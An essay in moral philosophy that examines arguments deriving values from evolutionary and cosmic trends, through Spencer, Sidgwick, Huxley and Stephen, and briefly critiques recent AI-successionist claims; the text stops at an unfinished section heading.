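# Deriving Values from Cosmic and Evolutionary Trends, and the Naturalistic Fallacy

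## How an argument from trends to values is built

A trend-to-value argument starts from a direction in nature or history and concludes that whatever lies in that direction is good, or that people ought to help bring it about. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer gave the best-known early version when he took the course of evolution as a guide to conduct. Other writers have since argued similarly from the development of class society, the growing complexity of matter since the Big Bang, and, more recently, the rise of artificial intelligence. Critics often dismiss all such arguments as "the naturalistic fallacy", but the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore coined that label in 1903 for the narrower error of taking "good" to mean the same as some other property, such as "pleasant" or "more evolved". Only some trend-to-value arguments commit Moore's error, and identifying them requires examining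 the steps of each argument.

### The four steps

The growth of cities makes a convenient invented example, because hardly anyone has built a creed on it. For about five thousand years, with interruptions, people have been gathering in cities, and the largest cities have become larger. Suppose an enthusiast concludes from this that big cities are good and that governments ought to build more of them. Written out in full, her argument has four lines:

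1. History (process P) tends toward larger cities (X).
2. What history tends toward is good.
3. So larger cities are good.
4. So we ought to promote larger cities.

Line 2 is the bridge premise, which links a factual statement to a conclusion about value. People who argue this way often leave it out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Ethics* reconstructs Spencer's case against helping the weak from two premises. The first is that natural selection will ensure the survival of the fittest, and the second is that a certain person is starving because he is ill, old and poor. The conclusion is that others ought not to help him. This does not follow, because nothing in the premises connects the ability to survive with moral goodness. Spencer's missing premise was that nature shows us what is good "by moving towards it". David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher,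 made the general point that premises about what is do not yield a conclusion about what ought to be.

The argument is valid once someone supplies the bridge premise. If history tends toward larger cities, and if what history tends toward is good, then larger cities are good. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises, and the bridge premise is usually the weaker of the two.

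The last step, from "larger cities are good" to "we ought to promote them", also needs premises about drawbacks, alternatives, and whether anyone's effort makes a difference. Many things are good without anyone being obliged to produce more of them. A bigger city may destroy a wetland, for example, or it may be growing so fast that official encouragement adds nothing.

### Facts, norms and two kinds of value

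A factual claim describes how things are, and a normative claim evaluates them or directs someone to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) similarly classes "good", "wrong" and "reason" as normative terms and "pink", "shiny" and "bigger than a bread box" as descriptive ones. Words such as "brave" and "cruel" seem to belong to both groups, because they describe a person and also judge her.

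Much of the persuasive force of trend-to-value arguments comes from words that can either describe a direction or express approval, such as "progress", "higher", "advanced" and "fit". A biologist who calls one beetle fitter than another means, roughly, that it can expect to leave more offspring, and is not praising it. Someone who writes that history *progresses* toward cities has included the bridge premise in the factual one, and the reader may accept both without noticing the second. Substituting neutral wording is a useful check. "History tends toward more people per square mile" states much the same trend without sounding like a recommendation.

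A second distinction is between intrinsic and instrumental value. A thing has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake, as many people think happiness is, and instrumental value if it is good because of what it brings about, as money is. If the enthusiast only means that large cities make people richer and healthier, then she values cities for the wealth and health they bring. The five thousand years of history are irrelevant to that claim, because cities would be worth building even if nobody had yet built one. She is offering a trend-to-value argument only if the direction of history itself is part of her reason for thinking cities are good.

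### What kind of thing a trend is

The factual premise can also be false, or hold for less time than the argument requires. Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, accused theorists of history of confusing trends with laws, which are universal in form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his view that a trend is a particular fact about what has happened somewhere over some period, and that it may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change.

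Popper used the example of a breaking thread, in a passage that Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints. Explaining why the thread broke requires a law (any thread of this structure breaks under more than one pound) and initial conditions (this thread has that structure, and someone hung two pounds on it). The law holds for every such thread, but whether a particular one breaks depends on the weight hung from it. Historical trends depend on conditions in the same way. Popper pointed out that nobody should expect Marx's trend toward the accumulation of means of production to persist in a rapidly shrinking population. The growth of cities likewise depends on farms that produce a surplus and on a way to carry it to town.

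Popper did not deny that trends exist or that observing them is useful. In a 1980 reply summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hudelson disputed Popper's reading of Marx. He argued that Popper had failed to rule out laws of social development and that Marx had not confused laws with trends. This may answer Popper's criticism of Marx, but it doesn't help a writer who can show that something has been rising but can't explain what keeps it rising.

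Trend-to-value arguments most often cite natural selection. Some differences between organisms are heritable, and some of those affect how many offspring an organism leaves, so traits that lead to more offspring become more common. Selection favors what works under present conditions, even if a different trait would work better later. Fish whose ancestors had good eyes have lost them after many generations in dark caves. "Evolution tends toward X" is therefore shorthand for a statement about which variants out-reproduced which others, and where. The principle does not depend on genes. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, the economist Robin Hanson states it for anything that tends to cause similar future things with the same tendency, including cultures and AI systems.

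Arguments from physics rest on two further terms, entropy and free energy. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's particles are compatible with its large-scale description. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall, or, for anything bigger than a handful of molecules, is overwhelmingly unlikely to fall noticeably. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. For a system held at a constant temperature T, with internal energy U and entropy S, it is F = U − TS. When gasoline burns in an engine, the total energy stays the same, but most of what could have done work ends up as heat in the surrounding air, which is called energy dissipation. A living body keeps its own entropy low by taking in free energy and giving off heat, but the total entropy of the body and its surroundings still rises.

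The second law of thermodynamics is a law in Popper's sense, so it appeals to anyone who wants a direction that no change of circumstances can reverse. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a 2022 founding text of effective accelerationism (a movement that wants to speed up technology, above all AI), cites thermodynamics and urges readers to follow the "will of the universe". But a law of rising entropy does not establish a law of rising intelligence, which would need its own evidence.

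### Four readings of the bridge premise

"What history tends toward is good" can mean at least four things. Much of the confusion in this literature comes from writers who defend one meaning and then draw a conclusion that follows from another.

On the **meaning reading**, the word "good" means "what history tends toward", as "bachelor" means "unmarried man". The bridge premise is then true by definition and needs no evidence. But a person can agree that history tends toward larger cities and still wonder whether larger cities are good without seeming to misunderstand a word, whereas someone who wonders whether bachelors are unmarried has misunderstood one. Moore built his open-question argument on this observation. Also, if "good" means no more than this, "larger cities are good" only repeats that history tends toward them and gives nobody a new reason to care.

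The **identity reading** drops the claim about what words mean and holds that goodness *is* the property of being what history tends toward, in the way that water is H2O. People used the word "water" competently for centuries without knowing any chemistry, and "Is water H2O?" was once a sensible question. For that reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Moore's argument in its usual form counts against definitions but not against identities of this sort. The identity still needs support. Chemists could use the composition of water to explain how it behaves, and a defender of this reading would have to show that the direction of history explains comparable things about goodness. The reading also has rivals, such as the philosopher David Copp's proposal that to be good is to be conducive to social cooperation, a natural property that doesn't involve a trend.

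The identity reading also implies that goodness changes whenever history changes course, since it holds that goodness is whatever history tends toward. If a disease had emptied the cities for a thousand years, empty cities would have been good during that time. She can accept this, but few people will agree with her. Or she can say that the disease would have been a calamity, but then she is judging the trend by some other standard and has given up the identity. The meaning reading has the same consequence.

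On the **evidence reading**, the trend is only a sign of goodness. Millions of people chose to move to cities, and presumably many of them found something there worth having. The value lies in what they found. The strength of the evidence depends on the process behind the trend. Free choices by people who know both ways of life are decent evidence, but a process that sorts organisms by number of offspring is much less obviously a guide to what is good. The sign can also mislead, because a peasant whom a landlord drove off the land adds as much to the city's growth as one who came willingly. On this reading, the enthusiast can conclude at most that larger cities are probably good, if other evidence permits.

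The **constraint reading** treats the trend only as a limit on what people can achieve. A plan that needs everyone to return to the villages will fail, whatever its merits, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. This is often sensible advice, but it no longer supports the conclusion that larger cities are good. Someone who accepts the constraint can consistently regret every new suburb and spend her career making cities more bearable.

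Different objections therefore apply to different readings, and refuting one reading may leave the others intact. Moore's open question applies to the meaning reading. The objection that natural processes produce both good and bad things is strongest against the identity and evidence readings, since on the constraint reading the products need not be good. Popper's warning that trends are not laws is most serious for the constraint reading, because a trend that might reverse next century is a poor guide to what is impossible. Another objection, to the final step from "good" to "ought", applies to every reading. It is that if the trend will continue whatever we do, it is hard to see what obligation it could give us.

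### Explaining a belief and justifying it

Evolution is also used in ethics to explain why people hold the moral beliefs they do. Darwin traced the moral sense to social instincts and the later development of an intellect able to look back on past actions and approve or disapprove of them. Nearly every human culture condemns incest, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the belief that it is wrong may have spread because it gave the groups that held it a survival advantage. This would explain the belief's origin without establishing whether incest is wrong.

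The two questions are easy to confuse. The biologist Edward O. Wilson revived interest in the evolution of morals with *Sociobiology* (1975). According to the encyclopedia, he answered the question of why we should be moral by pointing to our genetic inclination to be moral. But an inherited inclination is a cause, and answering that question requires a reason, since otherwise someone with an inherited inclination to cruelty could justify cruelty in the same way.

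Explaining why people hold a belief can still affect whether it is justified, mostly by weakening the justification. Philosophers such as Richard Joyce and Sharon Street have raised the worry that evolutionary pressures explain our moral beliefs without reference to moral facts, which would make it unclear why anyone should trust those beliefs. Copp replies that if being good just is being conducive to cooperation, then creatures that evolved to approve of cooperation evolved to approve of what is good. Whether or not this reply works, it relies on a claim about what goodness is, which Copp did not get from the history of our moral beliefs. The philosophers who raise the worry draw no new values from evolution, and neither side supplies the kind of bridge premise Spencer needed.

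### The argument in 2026

The argument now has adherents among people who work on AI. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a New York symposium of September 2025, with guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as a gathering of "AI successionists", who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and "the next step in cosmic evolution". Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that this label hides how many people who reject it also want posthumans to replace our species, provided that the posthumans are transformed versions of ourselves. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, states the argument in one sentence: AI can be viewed as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". The sentence omits the bridge premise that would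 connect its two halves. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that we should be proud of giving rise to designed minds, one of "four great stages of the universe", but he also granted that succession could have bad outcomes, which suggests that he has some standard of good besides the trend. Others accept the trend without endorsing it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI lab who thinks that nobody can now stop superintelligence and that permanent human disempowerment will follow, but who says this is "not my preferred outcome".

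## Herbert Spencer's derivation of ethics from evolution

Herbert Spencer (1820–1903) spent most of his working life on a "Synthetic Philosophy" that ran from physics through biology, psychology and sociology to ethics, and he regarded the earlier parts as preparation for the ethics. By 1879 he feared that his health would fail before he reached it, so he published its groundwork, *The Data of Ethics*, out of order. He also considered the work urgent because moral rules were losing their religious authority, and he thought few things would be more disastrous than for one moral code to collapse before another was ready. He hoped to build the new code on a science of evolution.

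Spencer used "evolution" to mean far more than the origin of species. In *First Principles* (1862), he defined it as "a change from an incoherent homogeneity to a coherent heterogeneity" (quoted in David Weinstein's *Herbert Spencer*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In other words, loose uniformity turns into organized variety. For example, a band in which everyone hunts and gathers becomes a town of bakers, judges and bricklayers who depend on one another. Spencer saw the same change in the earth, living things, languages and governments. His explanation was that force acts unevenly on whatever is uniform and breaks it up, and each difference then gives rise to others. He thought the universe would eventually reach equilibrium and dissolve back toward uniformity.

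### More evolved conduct

To get from this law to ethics, Spencer needed something that both evolves and can be right or wrong. He chose conduct, which he defined as acts adjusted to ends. This definition excludes the movements of an epileptic fit but includes the purposeful behavior of animals, which differ in how well they adjust their acts to ends. A microscopic pond creature swims at random and survives only as long as it happens to find food and avoid predators. An octopus or a squid hunts, hides, grips rocks and escapes behind a cloud of ink. A cod has to spawn a million eggs so that two may reach breeding age, whereas an elephant adjusts its acts to its needs so well that it can expect a long life.

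Spencer proposed to estimate life by multiplying its length by its "breadth", meaning the amount of activity (in humans, of thought, feeling and action) that goes on at once. By length alone, an oyster protected by its shell may rank above a cuttlefish, though the cuttlefish does far more in any given hour. Spencer gave no unit for breadth, so nobody can calculate the product. He also seems to have added breadth to avoid that ranking, which suggests he had already decided that the cuttlefish should rank higher.

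Spencer ranked human beings in the same way, placing "higher races" above "lower races" based on their food, clothing, houses and business. By using the word "higher", he includes part of his conclusion in what he presents as a fact about evolution.

Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", thought that the most evolved conduct serves the individual, its offspring and its fellows together. A hawk falls short because it can feed its brood only by killing small birds. In his view, conduct approaches the limit of its evolution when each creature can pursue its ends without preventing others from pursuing theirs, and it is more evolved still when they help one another. Spencer inferred that only permanently peaceful societies could reach that limit.

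### The test of pleasure

In the third chapter of *The Data of Ethics*, Spencer examines the words "good" and "bad". He argued that we call things good when they serve their ends well, as a knife does when it cuts, and bad when they don't, like an umbrella that lets in the rain. We likewise call conduct good when it serves the life of the agent, of his children or of other people. Conduct serves these same three ends better as it evolves, so he concluded that "good" is our name for "the relatively more evolved conduct".

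Spencer then asked whether these judgments take anything for granted, and answered that they assume life is worth living. His argument therefore does not go straight from trend to value. Someone who thinks life is a misfortune should condemn conduct that prolongs it, so Spencer held that the question "Has evolution been a mistake" had to be answered before drawing any conclusion about conduct. He thought optimists and pessimists disagree about whether life brings more pleasure than pain, but agree that this determines whether it is worth living. From this agreement he concluded that "the good is universally the pleasurable".

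Spencer supported this by imagining cases in which the usual effects of actions were reversed. If wounds felt pleasant and left people better able to work, if having one's pocket picked improved one's prospects, and if nursing the sick always increased their pain, we would stop condemning assault and theft and stop praising nurses. These cases show that pleasure and pain strongly affect our moral judgments, but not that nothing else does. A person could agree about all three and still value knowledge or fairness for its own sake. Some pessimists might also condemn life for its injustice rather than its pain.

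With the pleasure test included, Spencer's argument runs as follows:

1. Evolution tends toward conduct that produces more life, in length and breadth, for self, offspring and fellows.
2. More life of this kind brings a larger surplus of pleasure over pain.
3. A surplus of pleasure over pain is what makes anything good.
4. So the conduct toward which evolution tends is good.

The argument's value claim is in line 3, which does not mention evolution. If line 2 were false and more evolved creatures were on the whole more miserable, the same argument would show that more evolved conduct is bad. The argument is therefore close to the evidence reading of the bridge premise, on which a trend is only a sign of goodness, and it depends heavily on line 2.

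### Why pleasure should follow survival

Spencer defended the link between life and pleasure with an argument from natural selection. Pleasure is a feeling that a creature tries to get and keep, and pain is one that it tries to get rid of. So animals that enjoyed what injured them and hated what fed them would soon die out. The animals that remain must be those for which, "on the average", pleasant activities preserve life and painful ones endanger it.

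Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge utilitarian who judged conduct by the total happiness it produces, shared Spencer's view that happiness is the ultimate good. In *Methods of Ethics*, he accepted that this argument had some value but denied that anyone could safely pursue survival as a substitute for pleasure. He pointed out that a species can survive some harmful pleasures if it has other advantages. Civilized people enjoy many unhealthy things, as Spencer conceded. They also get intense pleasure from activities that do nothing for survival, and Sidgwick knew of no evidence that a cultivated person with keen and varied pleasures outlives one with a dull routine. So even if selection keeps most pleasures from being deadly, more life does not necessarily mean more pleasure.

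Spencer's account of moral feeling depends on inherited habit, though the selection argument does not. Natural selection has trouble explaining self-sacrifice. *The theory of evolution in its application to practice* (Sidgwick, 1876) quotes Darwin's admission that a man who died rather than betray his comrades would often leave no children to inherit his nobility. Spencer's explanation relied on the theory, associated with the French naturalist Lamarck, that parents pass on characteristics acquired through use. Our ancestors learned which kinds of action brought pleasure and which brought pain, and came to approve or disapprove of them. Spencer thought these reactions altered their nervous systems and passed to their descendants, who now experience them as moral intuitions. In a letter about Sidgwick's article, Darwin preferred to attribute self-sacrifice to the love of glory and approval.

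Spencer's forecast of the future relied even more on inherited habit. He held that any activity compatible with survival can become pleasant if circumstances require it for long enough. Peaceful, industrial society requires cooperation and sympathy, so people would eventually enjoy them as they now enjoy eating. The sense of duty would then fade, as it already has in an honest man who pays what he owes without thinking of the law or even his conscience.

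Acquired inheritance was a respectable belief in 1879, and Darwin held it too. Biologists have since rejected it as a general mechanism, and a merchant's lifetime of fair dealing does not make his children honest by birth. Parents can teach honesty, but teaching does not guarantee that anyone will come to enjoy being honest, and a single generation can abandon what it learned. Without Lamarckian inheritance, Spencer can still argue that pleasures usually help creatures survive, but he has no good reason to expect duty and pleasure to merge.

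### Absolute and relative ethics

Spencer also based his standard of right action on the expected merger. He called an act absolutely right only if it causes pleasure and no pain to anybody, either at the time or later. His examples are a healthy mother nursing her baby, a father playing with his son, and an artist of genius who earns a living from work he loves. He held that an act that causes any pain is partly wrong and can at best be the "least wrong" one available. He classed doing tedious work to support a family and dismissing a servant who steals as relatively right in this sense.

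Most present conduct falls into the relative class, and Spencer admitted that people often cannot tell which choice is least wrong. Nobody can say exactly, for example, how many broken plates justify dismissing a servant. Absolute ethics, by contrast, would be the code of fully adapted people in a fully adapted society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sidgwick objected that we cannot picture such people well enough to write their code, and that it would be a poor guide for people with our present desires anyway. The second objection is hard to answer, because a rule for households in which no servant ever steals does not help an employer decide what to do about one who does.

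### The state and the poor

Spencer nevertheless drew firm political conclusions. He thought that people become happy by exercising their faculties as they see fit, so each person should have as much liberty as is compatible with the same liberty for everyone else. He derived rights to life and liberty from this principle. He also believed that history was moving toward this liberty. War had produced "militant" societies under rigid central control, but commerce was turning them into "industrial" ones, in which the state does little more than protect citizens from force, fraud and invasion. He expected societies that respected rights to prosper and gradually replace those that did not.

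Spencer distinguished state poor relief from private charity. In *Social Statics* (1851) he opposed the Poor Law, under which parishes taxed property owners to support the destitute, but he did not object to voluntary help. *The Data of Ethics* praises people who give with discrimination over those who give to "good and bad" alike. Spencer warned that misery would become universal if the inferior never suffered from their inferiority. Yet he also said that the word "goodness" brings to mind, above all, helping the sick recover and helping the unfortunate to support themselves again. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, in which we ought not to help a starving old man because the fittest survive, therefore leaves out both his distinction between kinds of help and his appeal to happiness. His case against compulsory relief rests on a prediction that it causes more suffering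 than it prevents, which no general law about uniformity turning into variety can establish.

Spencer's changes of mind support this. In 1851 he held that citizens could withdraw from the state altogether, and that private ownership of land was a crime only a little less wicked than killing or enslaving people. He later gave up both positions, along with his support for universal suffrage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he dropped land nationalization because he came to think it would reduce general happiness, not because he had found a mistake in its derivation from equal liberty.

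### Evolutionist or hedonist?

Spencer can be read as an evolutionary ethicist, who thought conduct good *because* it is more evolved, or as a hedonist, who thought only pleasure good in itself and used evolution to find out how to get it. Many twentieth-century readers took the first view. Moore concluded in 1903 that Spencer had committed the naturalistic fallacy, and the historian Richard Hofstadter later presented him as a conservative who used biology to defend unrestrained capitalism.

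In his encyclopedia entry, revised in 2024, Weinstein argues that both men misread Spencer. In 1863 Spencer wrote to John Stuart Mill to protest against being counted an opponent of utilitarianism. He held that happiness was the ultimate end, but that people should work out from the laws of life which kinds of action tend to produce it and follow those rules, rather than aim at happiness case by case. He called this "rational" utilitarianism. He also told T. H. Huxley that "fittest" does not mean "best". Weinstein adds that philosophers of the period generally classed Spencer as a utilitarian, and he quotes A. G. Sinclair's 1907 verdict that Spencer was "an evolutionary hedonist and not an ethical evolutionist".

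*The Data of Ethics* mostly supports Weinstein, though Moore had noticed the hedonist passages too. Spencer could hardly have asked whether evolution was a mistake if he thought that being more evolved is what makes conduct good. He also claimed that moral conduct moves toward equilibrium, but at once explained that he did not mean the equilibrium of death, although he granted that the evolution of even the highest man ends there. If he had thought direction alone made things good, he would have had no reason to exclude that last stage. Late in life he lost much of his confidence that industrial societies would avoid war, but he did not conclude that war was becoming good.

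Read alone, some passages in Spencer do treat evolution as a moral authority. He wrote that performing every bodily function is in a sense a moral obligation, because a function would not have evolved unless it served the needs of life. A reader who began there could easily miss his condition that life must bring more pleasure than pain. Spencer was also so sure of a happy outcome that the condition rarely made a practical difference. He is best described as a hedonist about value who trusted evolution far too much as a guide to what is good.

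### Sidgwick's objection of 1876

Sidgwick had examined this trust three years before *The Data of Ethics* appeared, using Spencer's earlier books. He began his article in the first issue of the journal *Mind* by denying that the evolution of the moral sense supports any particular morality. Every moral principle people have held evolved somehow, including those that contradict one another, so we cannot tell the true ones from the false by asking whether they evolved. Their evolution does not discredit them all either, since the ability to do higher mathematics developed even later than the moral sense, and nobody distrusts mathematics for that reason.

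Turning to progress, he observed that writers on evolution more often imply than argue that the changes they trace are improvements, and that the physical evidence for evolution cannot prove it. If progress means increasing complexity, hardly anyone would maintain on reflection that complexity is desirable for its own sake. People want it for the happiness they expect from it, so happiness is the standard.

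Darwin had defined the general good differently, as rearing the greatest possible number of healthy, vigorous individuals. Sidgwick replied that living well is not the same as merely living. If it were, two equally numerous species would be equally good, an ancient species would be better than a recent one because it had proved it could last, and high fertility would outweigh the finest moral and intellectual gifts. He agreed with Darwin that a society has to survive before it can do anything else, but did not accept that every improvement makes a society better able to survive.

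That left complexity as a rough sign of happiness, and Sidgwick doubted that it was reliable enough to guide action. A more intense life may be intensely painful. A society also becomes more complex by dividing its labor, which can make each worker's life narrower and duller, and the workers are the ones who feel pleasure and pain. Sociologists who claimed to know the law of progress also seemed "hopelessly disagreed" about what came next. Auguste Comte, the French founder of positivism, thought that growing specialization required increasing central regulation, whereas Spencer thought that government should shrink to enforcing contracts and preventing interference. Even if someone learned to foresee social change, Sidgwick expected the knowledge to "define the limits within which the political art has to operate" rather than supply its principles. This is the constraint reading of the bridge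 premise, and Sidgwick gave evolution little more than that role in politics.

### Conflicting morals from one theory

The disagreements multiplied after 1876. By 1893 there were enough rival systems for C. M. Williams to survey them in *A Review of the Systems of Ethics*. Most of the systems' inventors accepted the same broad account of how species arise but chose different parts of it as a guide.

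John Fiske, Spencer's chief American popularizer, saw a religious purpose in evolution. He argued that the long helplessness of human infants had produced parental love and, from it, morality, and he took evolution's goal to be the perfection of the human spirit. The French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau explained morality without appealing to God or a final goal. In his *Sketch of a Morality Without Obligation or Sanction* (1885), he held that life tends to expand and overflow, so that a vigorous person gives to others out of abundance, without any duty to do so.

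Evolutionary thinkers differed even more in their politics. William Graham Sumner, a sociologist at Yale, thought that competition rewards industry and thrift, and that a state that shields people from the results of competition makes the capable pay for the incapable. Benjamin Kidd, a British civil servant, agreed in *Social Evolution* (1894) that progress requires competition, but argued that the losers have no rational motive to accept it. He concluded that a society needs religion to make people accept sacrifices for future generations, and he welcomed reforms that let the poor compete on equal terms. The Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin had observed animals in the Siberian winter and reported far more cooperation than combat. In *Mutual Aid* (1902) he treated cooperation as a major factor in evolution, and he looked forward to a society without a state or private capital.

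Sumner and Kropotkin could both cite biological evidence, since animals compete and cooperate, often within the same species. To derive a policy from either fact, each man had to decide which behavior people should imitate, and the evidence does not settle that.

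## T. H. Huxley's rebuttal and the replies to it

Thomas Henry Huxley (1825–1895), an English biologist who had publicly defended Darwin for more than thirty years, thought it a mistake to look to evolution for any moral guidance. He said so in "Evolution and Ethics", the Romanes Lecture he gave at Oxford in May 1893. He and Spencer had long disagreed about whether governments should interfere with competition, and *Jungle versus Garden*, a Clark University guide to Huxley's writings, traces the quarrel in print to 1871. The lecture still surprised people. The philosopher Andrew Seth remarked in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893) that such a conclusion, coming from evolution's pioneer and prophet, seemed "something like a palinode", or retraction.

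### The lecture's arguments

In *Evolution and Ethics, and Other Essays* (Huxley, 1894), which reprints the lecture, Huxley concedes that the struggle for existence made human beings the dominant animal, and that it rewarded cunning and ferocity along with curiosity and sociability. But he argues that once people live together under laws, some traits that served their ancestors become defects. Civilized societies use "axe and rope" to execute men who would once have been among the fittest.

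Huxley suspected that the phrase "survival of the fittest" had misled writers who reasoned that competition would improve society because it had improved plants and animals. "Fittest" suggests "best", which sounds like moral praise, but in biology "fittest" means only best suited to the current conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, its plants might become smaller and simpler until only lichens, diatoms (microscopic algae) and the organisms that color red snow survived. If it grew hotter, the Thames valley might suit only the animals of a tropical jungle. The survivors would be the fittest in both cases, but nobody would think them morally better than what they replaced.

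The lichens also count against the factual premise of many trend-to-value arguments. Huxley accepted that living things had on the whole become better organized. But he had insisted since 1862 that any theory of evolution must allow for species that stay the same for ages and others that become simpler.

Huxley then turned to the claim that morality is grounded in nature because moral feelings evolved. He thought they probably had evolved, but so had immoral feelings: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." If evolving were enough to recommend a feeling, it would recommend the thief's feelings too. This is an early instance of the indiscriminateness objection. Sidgwick had pointed out in 1876 that contradictory moral principles had all evolved, but a defender of evolutionary ethics might hope that the best of them would win in the end. That hope is harder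 to sustain with Huxley's examples, because theft and murder have persisted throughout human history.

Huxley also argued that learning how good and evil tendencies arose gives us no better reason to prefer the good ones than we had before. Similarly, he thought biologists may one day explain why people have a sense of beauty, but the explanation will not make anything look more or less beautiful.

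This argument about origins does not depend on the one about the thief. If cruelty and greed had never evolved and every human impulse were kind, nobody could object that thieves are as natural as philanthropists. But the history of kindness would still not show what is good about it.

Huxley knew that the advice to follow nature was much older than Darwin. The Stoics told people to live according to nature, and he thought later writers had done "immeasurable mischief" by taking this to mean that people should copy the natural world. The Stoics meant that people should obey reason, which they considered the highest part of human nature. They thought reason required people to love one another and return good for evil. Huxley thought their ethics would have been the same under any theory of how the world began. He was more critical of Alexander Pope's line that whatever is, is right. If it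 were true, he said, nobody would have a reason to improve anything.

### The garden

The following year, partly to answer his critics, Huxley wrote a long introduction to the lecture, the "Prolegomena" to *Evolution and Ethics* (1894). It begins with the view from his window on the Sussex downs, where grass, weeds and gorse had competed for thin soil since before Caesar landed. A few years earlier, someone had walled off a patch of this land, cleared it and planted trees, fruit and flowers from other parts of the world. Without a gardener, the walls would decay, animals would trample the beds, and the native weeds would choke the imported plants, until in a century or two little remained but foundations.

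The gardener does the reverse of what happens outside the wall. On the downs, far more plants sprout than the soil can feed, and frost, drought and competition kill those that do not suit the conditions. The gardener limits their number, gives each one space and shelter, and changes the conditions to suit the plants he wants. He can keep improving his plants without a struggle for existence by breeding from the ones he likes, as people did when they turned wild kale into cabbage.

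In Huxley's garden analogy, the gardener chooses plants by an ideal of use or beauty that does not come from wild nature. When Huxley applied the analogy to society, he replaced this ideal with the "general good", which he did not try to derive from evolution either. The analogy therefore shows that people can maintain something valuable against forces that would destroy it, but not which things are valuable.

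His next comparison shows that gap. He imagines English colonists landing in Tasmania in the eighteenth century, under an administrator as far above them in intelligence as they are above their cattle. The administrator begins by clearing away all native rivals, "whether men, beasts, or plants". Huxley treats the Tasmanians as part of the wild land outside the wall and never asks whether the colony has any right to remove them. His analogy gives him no reason to ask, because he takes the gardener's wishes as given.

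Huxley was more careful about the colonists. Laws would keep the strong from robbing the weak, and houses, drains and roads would protect everyone from the climate. But the population would then grow until people were again fighting over food. A purely scientific administrator would respond as gardeners and cattle breeders do, by getting rid of the incurably ill, the infirm old, the deformed and the surplus babies. Huxley rejected this for two reasons. He doubted that even the best judge of character could look at a hundred children under fourteen and tell which would make useful citizens. He also thought that people who got used to disposing of the weak would lose the sympathy that holds a society together. He concluded that a society should improve its members' living conditions but should not choose who may live or breed.

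Huxley called the development of sympathy and conscience the "ethical process", and he contrasted it with the "cosmic process", his name for evolution in general. He concluded that the ethical progress of society depends on combating the cosmic process, rather than imitating it or fleeing it as Indian and Stoic ascetics had. He did not expect a final victory, because conditions on Earth would one day decline and the cosmic process would overrun society, as the wild takes back a garden. He still thought society should resist it, so he did not treat even a trend that was bound to win as a guide to conduct.

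### The gardener is part of nature

Huxley's gardener is also a product of evolution, which is an obvious difficulty for his argument. Within days of the lecture, The Spectator's *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces* accepted his point about the "fittest" but objected that if people curb the cosmic process, their doing so must itself be a development of that process.

Huxley had already conceded this in a note to the printed lecture, where he wrote that, strictly speaking, the ethical process is part of the general process of evolution, just as the governor of a steam engine (the device that keeps it from running too fast) is part of the engine. The "Prolegomena" goes further and describes human beings, including their morals, as being as much products of the cosmic process as the humblest weed. If it is illogical for such a product to oppose the process, Huxley said, "I am sorry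 for logic", because the opposition is plain to see. He argued that the Forth Bridge is as much a work of nature as the river beneath it, yet every breeze strains it. Similarly, a man trying to snap a piece of string pulls one arm against the other, though both get their strength from the same body.

These examples show that one part of nature can work against another, but not that any part can work against the whole. Huxley's slogan relies on blurring this difference. He sometimes uses "cosmic process" for everything that happens in the universe and sometimes for the struggle in which organisms crowd one another out. People can combat that struggle, but they cannot combat the whole of what happens, because their own actions are part of it.

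Spencer used this concession in a letter to the *Athenæum*, a London weekly, citing Huxley's note against Huxley's lecture. He thought Huxley had returned to the theologians' division between man and nature, which leaves the origin of the moral person unexplained. In Spencer's view, life in society had gradually formed minds that restrain the struggle for existence, so the restraint was itself a result of evolution. Huxley's argument about lichens is a stronger objection to Spencer's followers than to Spencer, who had himself denied that "fittest" means "best".

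### Stephen on alliances

In *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), Leslie Stephen objected to Huxley's picture of nature as well as to his logic. Stephen, a critic and historian who had published his own evolutionary theory of morals, thought it unfair to call a wolf ruthless, because it knows no more about a sheep's feelings than a diner knows about an oyster's. He argued that wolves also depend on sheep, since they would starve if they ate them all. Each species depends on others through what he called "tacit alliances", and the alliances within a species are closer still. A bird that deserts her nest avoids many dangers, but birds would soon die out if they all did so.

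Stephen thought morality had grown out of these alliances. The group within which people keep the peace expanded from the family to the nation. A mother who protects her children does outwardly what an animal mother does by instinct, but she knows the danger and acts for their sake. Stephen agreed with Huxley that this change of motive was the greatest in the history of conduct, but insisted that it was "a development and not a reversal" of what came before.

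This is more believable as history than Huxley's sharp contrast, and Huxley had come close to it himself. His lecture claims that virtue is opposed "in all respects" to whatever brings success in the struggle for existence, but in the "Prolegomena" he concedes that the tribe with the most internal order and the most loyal mutual support would outlast its rivals.

Stephen went wrong when he turned the history into a moral test. He asked how any quality that weakens a race's vitality could properly be called moral, and said that he would reject any rule of conduct with that effect. By this test, charity that increases the number of dependent people is wrong, however kindly meant. The test is a bridge premise, and nothing he had said about birds or wolves supports it. A practice can help a people to survive and still be vile. His remarks on empire show where the test can lead. He condemned the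 slave trade and the massacres of native peoples, but he assumed that the "fittest race" would spread in any case, and he treated morality as a way to make the process gentler. His test gave him no way to ask whether the race ought to spread.

### Dewey on the garden

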